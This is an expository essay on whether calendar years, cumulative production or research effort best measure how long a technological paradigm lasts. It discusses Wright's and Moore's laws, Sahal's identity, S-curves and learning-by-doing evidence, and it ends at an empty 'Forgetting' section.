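# Calendar time, cumulative production and research effort as measures of how long a technological paradigm lasts

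## Years, units produced and research effort as measures of a technology's age

Many technologies improve along curves regular enough to extrapolate. A performance curve plots a technology's cost or performance, such as the price of a solar panel or the efficiency of a power station, against a measure of time or effort. That measure is usually calendar years, the number of units produced so far, or the amount of research done to find improvements. All three measure the technology's age, and they normally increase together.

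Cost is the most common choice for the vertical axis because it allows different technologies to be compared. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit for 62 technologies, including beer and transistors. They conceded that no single number captures performance. For example, a computer has a speed, a storage capacity and a size as well as a price, and a transistor inside a modern chip differs a good deal from the separate component of earlier decades. Engineers often prefer to plot how well a technology performs its function. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, reported that the improvement rates measured so far ranged from 3% to 65% a year, depending on the technology. The shape of these curves varies much less than the rate, and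 most are roughly exponential, meaning that performance changes by a similar percentage each year.

### Wright's curve and Moore's curve

In 1936, Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the cost of an aeroplane depends on the quantity built. Plotted on logarithmic axes, cost fell in a straight line as the number of planes built increased. A Wright-type law is the general form of this relationship, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production (the total number of units made up to a given date).

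C = B·Z^(−w)

C is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−w), whatever the starting point. The percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the learning rate. In Hirschmann's (1964) aircraft example, the eighth plane took 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. Engineers call this an 80% curve, and its learning rate is 20%.

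Wright used the average cost of all planes built so far, while most later authors use the cost of the latest unit. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the average cost is $100 for the first 10 units, $90 for the first 20 and $81 for the first 40. The choice of measure matters little over long runs. If the average cost of Z units is B·Z^(−w), their total cost is B·Z^(1−w), and the cost of one more unit is about (1 − w) times the average. The two costs therefore form parallel lines on logarithmic axes and have the same learning rate.

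Wright's conjecture concerned one model of aeroplane built repeatedly in one plant, where workers get quicker and managers remove waste. Others have gone beyond his evidence by applying the same formula to whole industries over decades, where it also has to cover new designs, materials and machinery. Nagy and colleagues give the usual justification for this wider use, which is that cumulative production is a proxy for the effort invested and that what people learn accumulates without loss.

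The rival law comes from electronics, where Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, described a trade-off in making chips. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, until the share of working chips drops and the cost per component rises again. At the time, the design with the lowest cost per component held about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this on a line through only five points, for circuits developed between 1959 and 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or by 37% a year.

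A Moore-type law keeps the form of this forecast and drops the chips. Cost falls, or performance rises, exponentially with calendar time:

C = A·exp(−mt)

Here t is the number of years elapsed, A is the initial cost, and m is the rate of decline. With m = 0.08, cost falls by 7.7% a year and halves in a little under nine years. Moore's forecast for components corresponds to an m of about 0.46.

According to Nagy and colleagues, the formula taken literally means that progress is inexorable and does not depend on things people control, such as research spending. Economists call innovation exogenous under a Moore-type law and endogenous, a product of economic activity, under a Wright-type law. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) attributes this reading to the economist William Nordhaus. Someone can plot progress against years and still believe that it depends on effort,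 as Moore did with chips. On raising the share of working devices, Moore wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed".

Research effort is a more direct measure of that work. It means the work spent on finding improvements, which analysts count in researchers, spending or patents, either per year or as a cumulative total. A cumulative research total can replace Z in the Wright-type formula without changing the algebra. However, suitable data are hard to obtain. Ayres (1987) noted in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* that companies seldom publish their industrial research spending, and that an analyst can rarely assign the spending to gains along one well-defined measure of performance.

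### Paradigms, S-curves and exhaustion

In both formulas, cost keeps falling towards zero for as long as years pass or factories keep producing. Real technical approaches eventually run out of room for improvement, and economists describe this using the term "paradigm", borrowed from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A paradigm is a basic technical approach that engineers improve until a different approach replaces it. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes a paradigm more fully, as including a body of practice, a shared understanding of why the practice works, often a standard design, and a sense among practitioners of which problems deserve attention. Because engineers in a field share all this, their improvements tend to continue in the same few directions for long periods.

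Dosi and Nelson use electronics as an example of one paradigm replacing another. Engineers working on thermionic valves, the glass tubes that switched and amplified signals in early electronics, worried about heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. Solid-state components made heat loss less important and miniaturisation much more important. The new paradigm changed both the speed of progress and what counted as progress, which is one reason why joining the curves of successive paradigms into a single long line takes some judgement. Dosi and Nelson reserve the phrase "radical innovation" for a change of paradigm, and treat every advance within a paradigm as normal progress, however large or fast.

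Within a paradigm, performance often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare attributes the levelling-off to physical limits, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships or the transmission capacity of copper wire. A paradigm is exhausted when further work within it yields little improvement.

Ayres attributed this to changes in the returns to research. In Ayres's account, a paradigm begins when a breakthrough, often in a neighbouring field, removes a long-standing obstacle. Cheap steel, for example, required furnaces that could hold about 1,540°C. Going from 1,300°C to 1,350°C had brought little benefit, but going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible and set off a rush of further inventions. After such a breakthrough, returns to research are high and may rise for a while as newcomers to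 the field build up common knowledge. Returns later decline as researchers use up the best ideas, until the field meets another barrier.

Ayres's numbers come from oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, which William Burton developed in 1913, cost $92,000 in research and doubled the petrol yield from a barrel. Its successors of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25% over the process before. Performance did not improve after 1942. The trend is less smooth than Ayres's summary of it. Each percentage point of improvement cost about $320,000 for the 1922 process, $310,000 for the 1936 process and $590,000 for the 1942 process, so most of the increase came between Burton's process and the 1922 one. Four processes in a single industry are weak evidence for a general law of decline, though Ayres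 thought few research managers would dispute it.

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the efficiency of American coal-fired plants, meaning the share of the coal's energy they turned into electricity, from 1882 onwards. The earliest plants managed less than 3%. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years and then stayed at 32–34% for about half a century. The plateau is partly due to physical limits. The steam cycles in current designs have a theoretical maximum efficiency of around 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and other equipment reduce that by nearly a third. But European and Japanese plants kept improving after American ones stopped, and McNerney and colleagues suppose that the American average reflects a balance between fuel savings and the cost of a more elaborate plant.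 A technology can therefore stop improving before it reaches its physical limit, at a point that depends on what further improvement is worth.

Writers on the S-curve disagree about what belongs on the horizontal axis, mostly without remarking on it. Ayres describes the curve as performance over time. The management consultant Richard Foster, whose version the MIT lecture presents, plotted performance against effort. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, a teaching text, labels the axis "effort", which it says could be time, investment of resources or something similar. The choice makes little difference for the history of coal plants, because years, plants built and engineering work all increased together. The flat stretch after 1960 looks much the same on any of these axes, so the curve alone cannot show whether American engineers ran out of time or of improvements worth making.

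### Sahal's identity

The reason that such different measures can produce the same picture is a short piece of algebra, which Devendra Sahal published in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g from a starting level Z₀:

Z = Z₀·exp(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting this into the Moore-type law gives

C = A·exp(−(m/g)·ln(Z/Z₀)) = A·(Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

This is a Wright-type law with w = m/g and B = A·Z₀^(m/g). Conversely, a Wright-type law and exponential growth in Z together imply a Moore-type law with m = wg. By the same derivation, if cumulative research effort grows exponentially, cost is also a power of that effort, with its growth rate in place of g.

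*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that Moore's law and Wright's law can be indistinguishable even in noisy data. When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the paper's statistical versions of the two laws become the same model, with the same expected forecasting error.

If a technology's cost falls at m = 0.08 while its cumulative production Z grows at g = 0.25, then w = 0.08/0.25 = 0.32, and each doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80. An analyst could correctly report this as a decline of about 8% a year or as a learning rate of 20%, because Z doubles every 2.8 years and cost falls by 20% in that time. A 20% learning rate is realistic, since Irwin (1994) found that rates averaged 20% across seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992.

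A good fit to either law is therefore weak evidence about causes. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, asks readers to imagine that solar panels get 20% cheaper every two years for some reason unrelated to how many are made. If cumulative production also happens to double every two years, a plot of cost against production shows a perfect learning curve with a 20% learning rate. A government that subsidised production because of that plot would get more panels, but they would be no cheaper than they would have been without the subsidy.

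If g doubles to 0.50 and everything else stays the same, cost under the Moore-type law still falls to exp(−0.8), or 45% of its starting level, after ten years. Under the Wright-type law, cost falls to 148^(−0.32), or 20%, because cumulative production grows 148-fold over the ten years instead of 12-fold. It reaches 45% after only five years. The table adds two cases in which production slows or stops.

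| Growth rate of cumulative production (g) | Z after ten years, as a multiple of its start | Cost under the Moore-type law | Cost under the Wright-type law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (production stops) | 1 | 45% | 100% |
| 0.125 | 3.5 | 45% | 67% |
| 0.25 (the past trend) | 12 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 148 | 45% | 20% |

The last row assumes that factories double their output overnight and then keep expanding at the faster rate, because yearly output equals g times Z and g doubles at once. If yearly output instead starts from its old level and begins to grow at 0.50, Z rises about 75-fold in ten years and the Wright-type law puts cost at 25%. A cumulative total responds to a surge with a delay because past production still makes up much of it.

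Calendar time and cumulative production predict a technology's costs about equally well while production grows exponentially, just as a car's age and mileage predict its next repair equally well if its owner drives the same distance every year. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case they examined. Lafond and colleagues accordingly consider a Moore-type law, based on time, just as good as a Wright-type law, based on cumulative production, and more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts. For judging a policy that would change production, they use the Wright-type law, provided that production really does cause costs to fall. Dosi and Nelson remark in a footnote that one can easily restate Moore's law in terms of cumulative output, because output has grown exponentially. That is correct for the past, but the two versions give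 different forecasts once output departs from its trend.

The same ambiguity affects how long a paradigm lasts. If a paradigm can absorb only a certain total amount of research effort, a surge of work exhausts it sooner, but if exhaustion depends on the passing of years, the surge doesn't change the date. Past experience gives little guidance on which is right, because research effort has usually grown fairly gradually, limited by how quickly people can be hired and trained. Automated AI research could end that gradual growth in the field of AI itself, because a developer can run many copies of a system that does research, multiplying research effort within a few years. The current approach to building AI would then run out in a fraction of the time that its past progress suggests if exhaustion depends on effort, or in about the same time if it depends on years.

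## The case for calendar time

The argument for calendar time is that most improvements in a technology come from science and other industries, at a pace that the field's own output and research budget barely alter. If so, elapsed time is a better proxy for progress through a paradigm than the field's cumulative production or research effort, and a field that suddenly doubled its research would not exhaust its paradigm much sooner.

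### Performance against years and against patents

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) provide the broadest evidence in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*. They assembled performance records for 28 technological domains. A domain is a set of products that serve one function and rely on one body of knowledge, which makes it fairly close to a paradigm. They fitted each record with an exponential in time and with a power law in the number of patents, which stood in for effort. They judged each fit by r², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. The exponential in time had an r² above 0.7 in all 28 domains, while the power law in patents had an r² below 0.5 in nine of them.

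Where patents and performance both grew exponentially, a power law must also fit, by Sahal's identity, so the two measures can be told apart only in domains where patents grew in some other way. Suppose a field starts with 100 patents and adds 100 a year, while performance improves by 10% a year. The patent total doubles after one year, then after another two, four and eight years. Performance rises by 10%, 21%, 46% and 114% over those four periods. A power law requires the same percentage gain at every doubling, so it fits this field badly, while an exponential in time fits it perfectly.

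Real domains behaved similarly. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates wherever patents had not grown exponentially, although performance in those domains still followed a Moore-type law. Under a stricter standard that added confidence intervals to r², all 28 domains still passed against time, but fewer than half passed against patents.

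Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, call the exponential trend the Generalized Moore's Law. They regard it as fundamental over the long term and independent of effort variables such as the total number of patents.

The fits alone do not justify going that far. An r² of 0.7 is a modest standard for two quantities that both rise for decades. It is even easier to reach with the data that Singh and colleagues recommend for long-term trends, which include only record-setting performance and so can never fall. The comparison with patents also favors time, because analysts know the year exactly but can only roughly estimate effort from patent counts, and errors in that estimate lower r² even if effort is the real cause of progress. Magee and colleagues cautioned that the exponential is imperfect even where r² is above 0.9, and treated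 it as a base for more complicated descriptions.

Calendar time has a clear practical advantage because a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to decide what counts as effort. If performance improves at 30% a year while patents grow at 10% and revenue at 20%, the exponent relating performance to effort is 3 when patents measure effort and 1.5 when revenue does. The yearly rate is 30% in both cases. Magee and colleagues list this among their main findings, though it follows from the algebra, since the time trend doesn't include an effort variable.

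Singh and colleagues also question the S-curve. They cite Clayton Christensen, who found that the flattening in component performance was specific to individual firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent limit in the optical equipment used to print chips did not last. In their view, long records look like random fluctuations around an exponential, and a short stretch of one can easily resemble an S. The plateau in American coal plants partly supports them, since European and Japanese plants kept improving, but the physical limit on steam cycles means the exponential could not have continued indefinitely.

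### Single designs and changing designs

In the working paper, Magee and colleagues suggested that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design made in a given factory, and that a Moore-type law better describes long-term change across a variety of designs.

Theodore Wright's evidence came from a single model of aeroplane built in one plant. But a product changes over several decades, and its cumulative total adds together units that have little in common. Makers of solid-state components gained little practice from the millions of glass valves made before them, yet a long curve for electronic switches would count both. Knowledge is most of what carries over from one design to the next, and much of it may come from people who have never made the product.

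In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, Clancy takes a more favourable view of learning but sees a similar limit to it. Clancy thinks production experience reduces costs where a company can keep adjusting a standard process, but would not count on it where the method of manufacture or the structure of the technology has to change completely.

### Improvement before commercial production

A Wright-type law predicts that cost will not fall unless cumulative production grows, so it has particular difficulty with technologies that improve before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 science-based technologies that improved quickly at this stage.

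Funk later discussed the study in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) and gave most of the credit to new materials that made better use of a physical phenomenon. Advances in science helped researchers find these materials and better designs for products and processes.

A defender of cumulative production could count prototypes, since small totals double quickly. A laboratory that goes from 10 prototypes to 80 has completed three doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would cut cost by almost half. But counting prototypes stretches the idea of production experience a long way. The eightieth device is better mainly because it contains a different material, which the researchers may have found by studying physics and chemistry, without much help from the previous 79 devices.

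These technologies are therefore good evidence that production is not the only cause of improvement. They are much weaker evidence that calendar time is a better measure than research effort, because the improvements came from people doing research. Singh and colleagues cite the study for the point that simple experience curves leave out the role of research and development.

### Ideas from other industries and from science

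For calendar time to be more than a convenient summary, improvements must come from outside a field at a steady rate. Basnet and Magee built a model in which spillovers, the movement of knowledge from one field to another, produce exponential progress.

They start from the idea that inventors combine existing ideas, often by analogy with another field. Their main example is the Wright brothers, who recognised that a pilot, like a cyclist, would have to balance the machine actively, which many of their rivals had missed. The brothers learned from birds that wing tips could control rolling, and then worked out how to twist the wings so that they would act like the vanes of a windmill. None of these ideas required experience of making aeroplanes.

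In the model, each successful combination joins a common pool of working ideas and can be used in further combinations. The pool grows roughly exponentially because new ideas are made from old ones. A fixed set of basic ideas would eventually run out of useful combinations, so continued growth depends on science to supply new physical effects. Science in turn depends on technology for its instruments. For example, better lens grinding led to better telescopes, which led to new discoveries in astronomy.

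Fields draw on the same pool but improve at different rates. In the model, two properties of their products explain the difference. The first is how strongly the parts interact. When many parts interact, improving one often causes a problem elsewhere, such as waste heat, which engineers have to solve before they can use the improved part. Machines that carry power tend to have more such interactions than chips that process information. The second property is how performance changes with size or another design variable. For instance, doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its cost by about 40%, according to a 1974 study by Bela Gold that Basnet and Magee cite.

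This gives calendar time a plausible meaning. For any one field, the growth of the common pool works like an external clock, and the structure of the field's products determines how much the field gains from that growth. A company that makes more units, or even hires more engineers, has little effect on how fast the pool grows.

The model's weakness is that it has no variable for the number of researchers or their spending. It takes the rate at which inventors combine ideas as given, although that rate presumably depends on how many inventors are working and how many combinations they try. If the world's research effort grew faster, the pool would probably grow faster too. The model therefore supports the view that a single field cannot do much to speed up its own progress, but it cannot show that progress would keep the same schedule if research increased everywhere.

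### How falling costs can imitate learning

In many industries, cost and cumulative production form a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes the evidence for cumulative production look strong. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed that such a line can appear even if nobody learns anything from production, because lower costs lead to lower prices, and lower prices lead people to buy more.

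Suppose that cost falls for two reasons, learning from production and exogenous progress at a constant rate h:

C = A·exp(−ht)·Z^(−w)

Here w is the true learning exponent. If cumulative production Z grows at rate g, cost falls each year at the rate

m = h + wg

Output also grows for two reasons. Demand would grow at some rate d even at constant prices, because population and incomes rise. Falling prices add to this. If prices fall in line with costs, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, then

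g = d + εm

An analyst who fits a Wright-type law to this industry and ignores exogenous progress will report m/g as the learning exponent. Solving the two equations gives

m/g = (h + wd)/(d + εh)

The estimate equals the true exponent w if there is no exogenous progress (h = 0). If there is, the estimate is too high whenever εw is below 1, where ε is the price elasticity. With a true exponent of 0.25, for example, the estimate is too high for any product with a price elasticity below 4, which includes most ordinary products.

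Nordhaus's example uses h = 0.01, d = 0.04 and ε = 1. The table converts the exponents into learning rates.

| True exponent (w) | True learning rate | Estimated exponent (m/g) | Estimated learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 0.40 | 24% |

In the top row, production has no effect on cost. Cost falls by 1% a year for other reasons while output grows by 5% a year, yet the analyst still finds a plausible learning curve.

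In Clancy's solar example, production again has no effect on cost, and demand grows only because prices fall, doubling with each 20% reduction. With w and d both zero, the formula reduces to 1/ε, so the slope of the apparent learning curve depends entirely on how buyers respond to price. The elasticity is about 3.1, which gives an estimated exponent of 0.32 and a learning rate of 20%.

Nordhaus then tried to separate learning from a time trend in real data. For American businesses outside farming, productivity grew by about 1% a year between 1948 and 2007. Using cumulative output alone, he estimated a believable learning exponent of 0.28. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, which means that each doubling of cumulative output would have more than quadrupled productivity. That would match the actual growth rate only if productivity had otherwise fallen by roughly 7% a year.

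Results for 34 industry groups were no more stable. Without a time trend, only four had learning exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range that Nordhaus considered plausible. The correlation between estimates made with and without the trend was 0.009. Nordhaus concluded that energy and climate models should not rely on these estimates, because a model that overestimates learning will favour technologies whose costs only appear to fall as production grows.

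These tests make ordinary learning rates hard to trust, but they don't establish that time is the better measure. The regressions fail because output and time rise together, so the estimated time trend is as unreliable as the estimated learning exponent. Researchers can separate the two effects only when production departs sharply from its trend, as it did in the Second World War. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that a time trend and production experience each accounted for about half of the fall in costs in that period.

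Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, questioned whether learning explains falling costs, even where production clearly matters. Theodore Wright proposed three explanations for the falling cost of aeroplanes, but only one is unambiguously organisational learning. The other two are also compatible with economies of scale, in which a factory has lower costs because it is producing more now, regardless of what it produced in the past. The Boston Consulting Group nevertheless built its business around the experience curve, and claimed in 1968 that costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. Thompson accepted that the relationship between cost and cumulative output is among the best documented in economics, but found too little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it. This objection weakens cumulative production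 as a measure but does little to support calendar time, because a surge in production would still reduce costs through economies of scale.

### Effort hidden inside a time trend

The main objection to calendar time is that a steady trend may result from steadily growing research effort. Suppose that cost is inversely proportional to the 0.2 power of research effort, and that effort grows by 5% a year. Cost then falls by about 1% a year, the same as the exogenous progress in Nordhaus's example, and an analyst without data on research would attribute the fall to time. If research effort began to grow by 10% a year, the apparent time trend would double to about 2% a year.

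Nordhaus defines exogenous progress as every cause of falling costs other than learning from production, including spillovers, economies of scale, fundamental inventions and the returns to research and development. Singh and colleagues likewise accept that their formula only appears to make performance depend on time alone, and that the trend includes gains from science, spillovers and larger-scale production. Much of the evidence for calendar time is therefore evidence against cumulative production, and would support a measure based on research just as well.

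The domains whose patents did not grow exponentially are harder to explain this way, since effort there seems to have departed from its usual growth while performance did not. Their weight as evidence depends on how well patents measure effort. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found a significant correlation between patent counts and research spending, so the measure has some value. But a minor adjustment and a major breakthrough can each produce one patent, and companies can change how readily they patent without changing how much research they do.

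Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that a measure combining the importance and immediacy of a field's patents had a correlation of 0.76 with the field's rate of improvement. Singh and colleagues divided almost the entire US patent system into 1,757 domains and estimated how quickly each was improving, from 1.9% a year for a group of hair-removal and skin-treatment devices to 228.8% for a type of network software. The number of patents in a domain had little relation to its estimated rate. This could mean that effort matters little, or that counting patents is a poor way to measure useful effort.

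Random errors in patent counts would scatter the points around a power law and lower r². If effort grew exponentially, such errors alone would not give the patent record a different shape. For effort to explain steady progress in these domains, either the amount of research behind each patent must have grown over time, or much of the relevant research must have happened in other fields.

The second possibility, as in the spillover argument, is that effort causes progress, but the effort of a much wider group of researchers counts. If so, a surge of automated research confined to AI would leave most of the outside sources of progress unchanged, but one that also reached materials science, chip design and mathematics would speed up those sources and make calendar time an unreliable measure.

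## The case for cumulative production

A manufacturer has to find out which parts fail, which steps waste time and which tools would help, and it learns much of this by making the product. Ideas from science and other industries, by contrast, reach it whether or not it makes anything. If most improvements come from making the product, each unit made uses up some of the improvements available, and a surge in production would exhaust a paradigm sooner.

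### From Wright's aeroplanes to learning by doing

Mishina noted in *Learning by New Experiences* that, despite years of data gathering, one of Theodore Wright's data series covered fewer than 150 planes and another fewer than 40. Even the longer series spans only about seven doublings of output. Within that range, the labour, materials and overheads needed for each plane all fell as the factory built more. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard credits Wright's estimates with making a 20% learning rate widely accepted among engineers.

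Wright gave several reasons for the savings. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes disrupted their work. The time spent setting up machines was spread over more planes, which lowers the cost of each plane even if nobody has learned anything. Better tools and standard procedures also let the factory use less-skilled workers. Mishina suspects that Wright did not much mind whether the horizontal axis showed total output or the rate of output. Planes took so long to build, and customers ordered so few, that a monthly rate would have been hard to measure.

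Economists later built a general theory, called learning by doing, on the idea that people get better at producing things by producing them. Kenneth Arrow made it part of a theory of economic growth in 1962. According to an article from the Minneapolis Fed, he believed that repeating essentially the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment, since workers keep facing new problems as they get new equipment.

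Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, recount an early example from the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. That average is as consistent with a steady time trend as with learning. Their own, much more detailed data cover nearly 200,000 cars built over a year at an assembly plant, just after the company had redesigned the car and reorganised the plant. The average car had about 70 defects at first and more than 80% fewer eight weeks later, although the plant's equipment stayed essentially the same. General advances in science could hardly have produced such a large gain in eight weeks.

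A second shift started seven weeks after the first, and almost from the start its cars had fewer defects than the first shift's cars made at the same time. The plant had evidently built most of what it had learned into its equipment and organisation, so the gains did not depend on particular workers. Levitt and colleagues concluded that experience gives managers an opportunity to raise efficiency but does not raise it by itself.

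The same plant had made the previous models for more than six years, and their defect rates had changed only slightly in the final year. A Wright-type law predicts this kind of slowdown. If yearly output is steady, a seventh year adds only about a fifth of a doubling to cumulative output, which yields an improvement of about 5% at a 20% learning rate. A plot of defect rates against years would make the old models look nearly exhausted, even if each further doubling of cumulative output could still bring the usual gain.

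### Production as a proxy for effort

Learning by doing requires that people learn from production itself. A weaker version of the case for cumulative production requires only that total effort, of any kind, grow along with total output.

There are good reasons to expect a technology to improve as more of it is produced. Engineers learn more about faults when their factory makes more units. Sales also pay for research. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite evidence that solar manufacturers funded research and cost reduction with revenue from panel sales. Lafond and colleagues mention that experience may also lead firms to expect higher future production, which would give them more reason to invest in research.

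The Boston Consulting Group came close to this weaker version in its 1973 paper *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, which called the effect beyond question but conceded that nobody had adequately explained its mechanism. The group had observed that costs do not fall as expected where firms restrict capital investment, and that firms replace a good deal of labour with capital as they move down the curve. A manager who made more units without investing in better ways to make them could not count on the usual savings.

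If production is just a proxy for research effort, it is a good measure only while the ratio of the two stays roughly constant. A firm that tripled its research without making more units would improve faster than one would expect from its production record.

### How random trials produce a power law

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explained the Wright-type law as the result of random search through a fixed population of technical possibilities. Suppose that engineers try new production methods one at a time. Each trial draws a possible cost at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the engineers adopt the new method only if it is cheaper than their best so far. After n trials, their cost is the lowest of n random numbers. On average, n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected cost is

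C = 1/(n + 1)

This gives 0.1 after nine trials and 0.01 after 99.

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) explain why the curve has this shape. If the current cost is c, each trial has probability c of finding a lower cost, and a successful trial halves the cost on average. Engineers therefore need about 10 trials to find an improvement at a cost of 0.10, and about 20 at 0.05. On average, each improvement takes about twice as many trials as the one before.

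Cheap methods may be rarer than this assumes. Suppose that the chance of drawing a cost below c is c^γ, where a higher γ means that good methods are harder to find. The best of n draws then lies roughly where n·c^γ = 1, which gives

C ≈ n^(−1/γ)

A γ of 1 gives a learning rate of 50% for each doubling of trials, and a γ of 3 gives about 20%.

Muth found the theory consistent with other features of real cost records, including slow improvement at the start, irregular progress and an eventual end to cost reduction. Costs stop falling in this model because a fixed population of possibilities contains a cheapest one, and more trials achieve nothing once engineers have found it. Exhaustion therefore depends on the number of trials.

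McNerney and colleagues extended the search to products whose parts affect one another. In their model, changing one component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. Engineers pick a component at random, draw new costs for it and for the components that depend on it, and keep the changes only if the combined cost of the group falls. One low draw is often not enough, because a high cost elsewhere in the group can cancel it. Over many trials, cost falls as

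C ∝ n^(−1/(γd))

The table applies this formula with γ = 1.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Learning rate per doubling of trials | Increase in total trials needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 4 | 16% | 16-fold |

More interconnected designs improve more slowly, but the total number of components does not affect the long-run learning rate. If some components have more connections than others, the one that improves most slowly eventually dominates the product's cost. Progress may then come in occasional large steps separated by long periods of little change. A product with γd = 3 has a learning rate of about 20%, which is common in real industries, but this only weakly supports the model because γ is hard to measure independently.

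In both models, cost depends on the number of trials, not on elapsed years. With γd = 3, a thousand trials reduce cost to about a tenth of its starting level, whether engineers run 100 a year for ten years or all 1,000 in one year. If they stop running trials, cost stays the same. Interactions between parts also slow improvement in Basnet and Magee's model, but there a common pool of ideas sets the pace. Slow progress in highly connected products is therefore consistent with both this model and the trial-based ones.

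A trial is also different from a unit of output. An earlier model by Auerswald and colleagues had a parameter for the number of units made per attempted change, which McNerney and colleagues set to one for simplicity. They describe cumulative production as the most common proxy for the number of trials, and list investment, research spending and even time as alternatives. In their model, a factory that doubled its output without testing more changes would improve no faster. A laboratory, meanwhile, could run thousands of trials in simulation without making anything. The search models thus support effort as a measure more directly than they support production. They also assume that engineers search blindly, although McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer should be able to do better.

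### Time and output in the chemical industry

Lieberman (1984) compared calendar time with cumulative output in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, using data on 37 chemical products. Studying many products helps separate the two measures because the same years pass for all of them while their output grows at different rates. Suppose that, over ten years, the cumulative output of one chemical doubles once and that of another doubles three times. With a 20% learning rate, the first should become 20% cheaper and the second 49% cheaper, whereas a time trend common to both would predict the same percentage fall in price for each.

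Lieberman found a strong and consistent learning effect that depended on the industry's cumulative output and investment rather than on calendar time. Economies of scale were statistically significant but small by comparison. Lafond and colleagues note that Lieberman also corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's error to carry over into the next. Autocorrelation can make a relationship between two series look more certain than it is.

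This is better evidence than a good fit for a single product, but it does not rule out calendar time. Magee and colleagues give each domain its own yearly rate, which is harder to rule out than a common trend. A chemical that became cheaper for reasons other than cumulative production would also have sold more. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, and Lieberman found that market concentration strongly influenced how flexible prices were.

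The steepness of the learning curves varied with research spending and capital intensity. If firms learned to cut costs through production alone, neither should have affected the steepness much. Together with the result for cumulative investment, this favours the weaker version of the case, in which production is a proxy for several kinds of effort.

### Which units to count

To use cumulative production, an analyst must decide which units belong to the same technology. Atouife and Jenkins show how much this choice can matter for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), do the same job with different materials and manufacturing processes. About 24 gigawatts of electrolysers exist, almost all of them alkaline and only about 1 gigawatt PEM.

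At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost of the core PEM equipment from $600 to $300 per kilowatt requires cumulative capacity to grow about 8.6-fold. If only PEM production lowers PEM costs, capacity must reach roughly 9 gigawatts, and buyers would spend about $3 billion to get there. If both types share one learning curve with the same learning rate, their combined capacity must reach about 200 gigawatts, at a cost of about $60 billion. A Moore-type law avoids having to choose which production to count because it does not use a count of units.

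Production experience with one version of a product usually carries over only partly to another. Lockheed built several versions of its L-1011 airliner in the same plants, including one with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between the short version and the others, and expected even less overlap between entirely different aircraft. At the car plant, Levitt and colleagues found that each new variant started with many more defects and also increased errors on the variants already in production.

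Some costs may not respond to production. In McNerney and colleagues' coal history, the cost of building American power stations fell between 1902 and 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated for 130 years without a long-term trend. Utilities' cumulative output grew throughout, but that experience could not make coal steadily cheaper.

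### Forgetting

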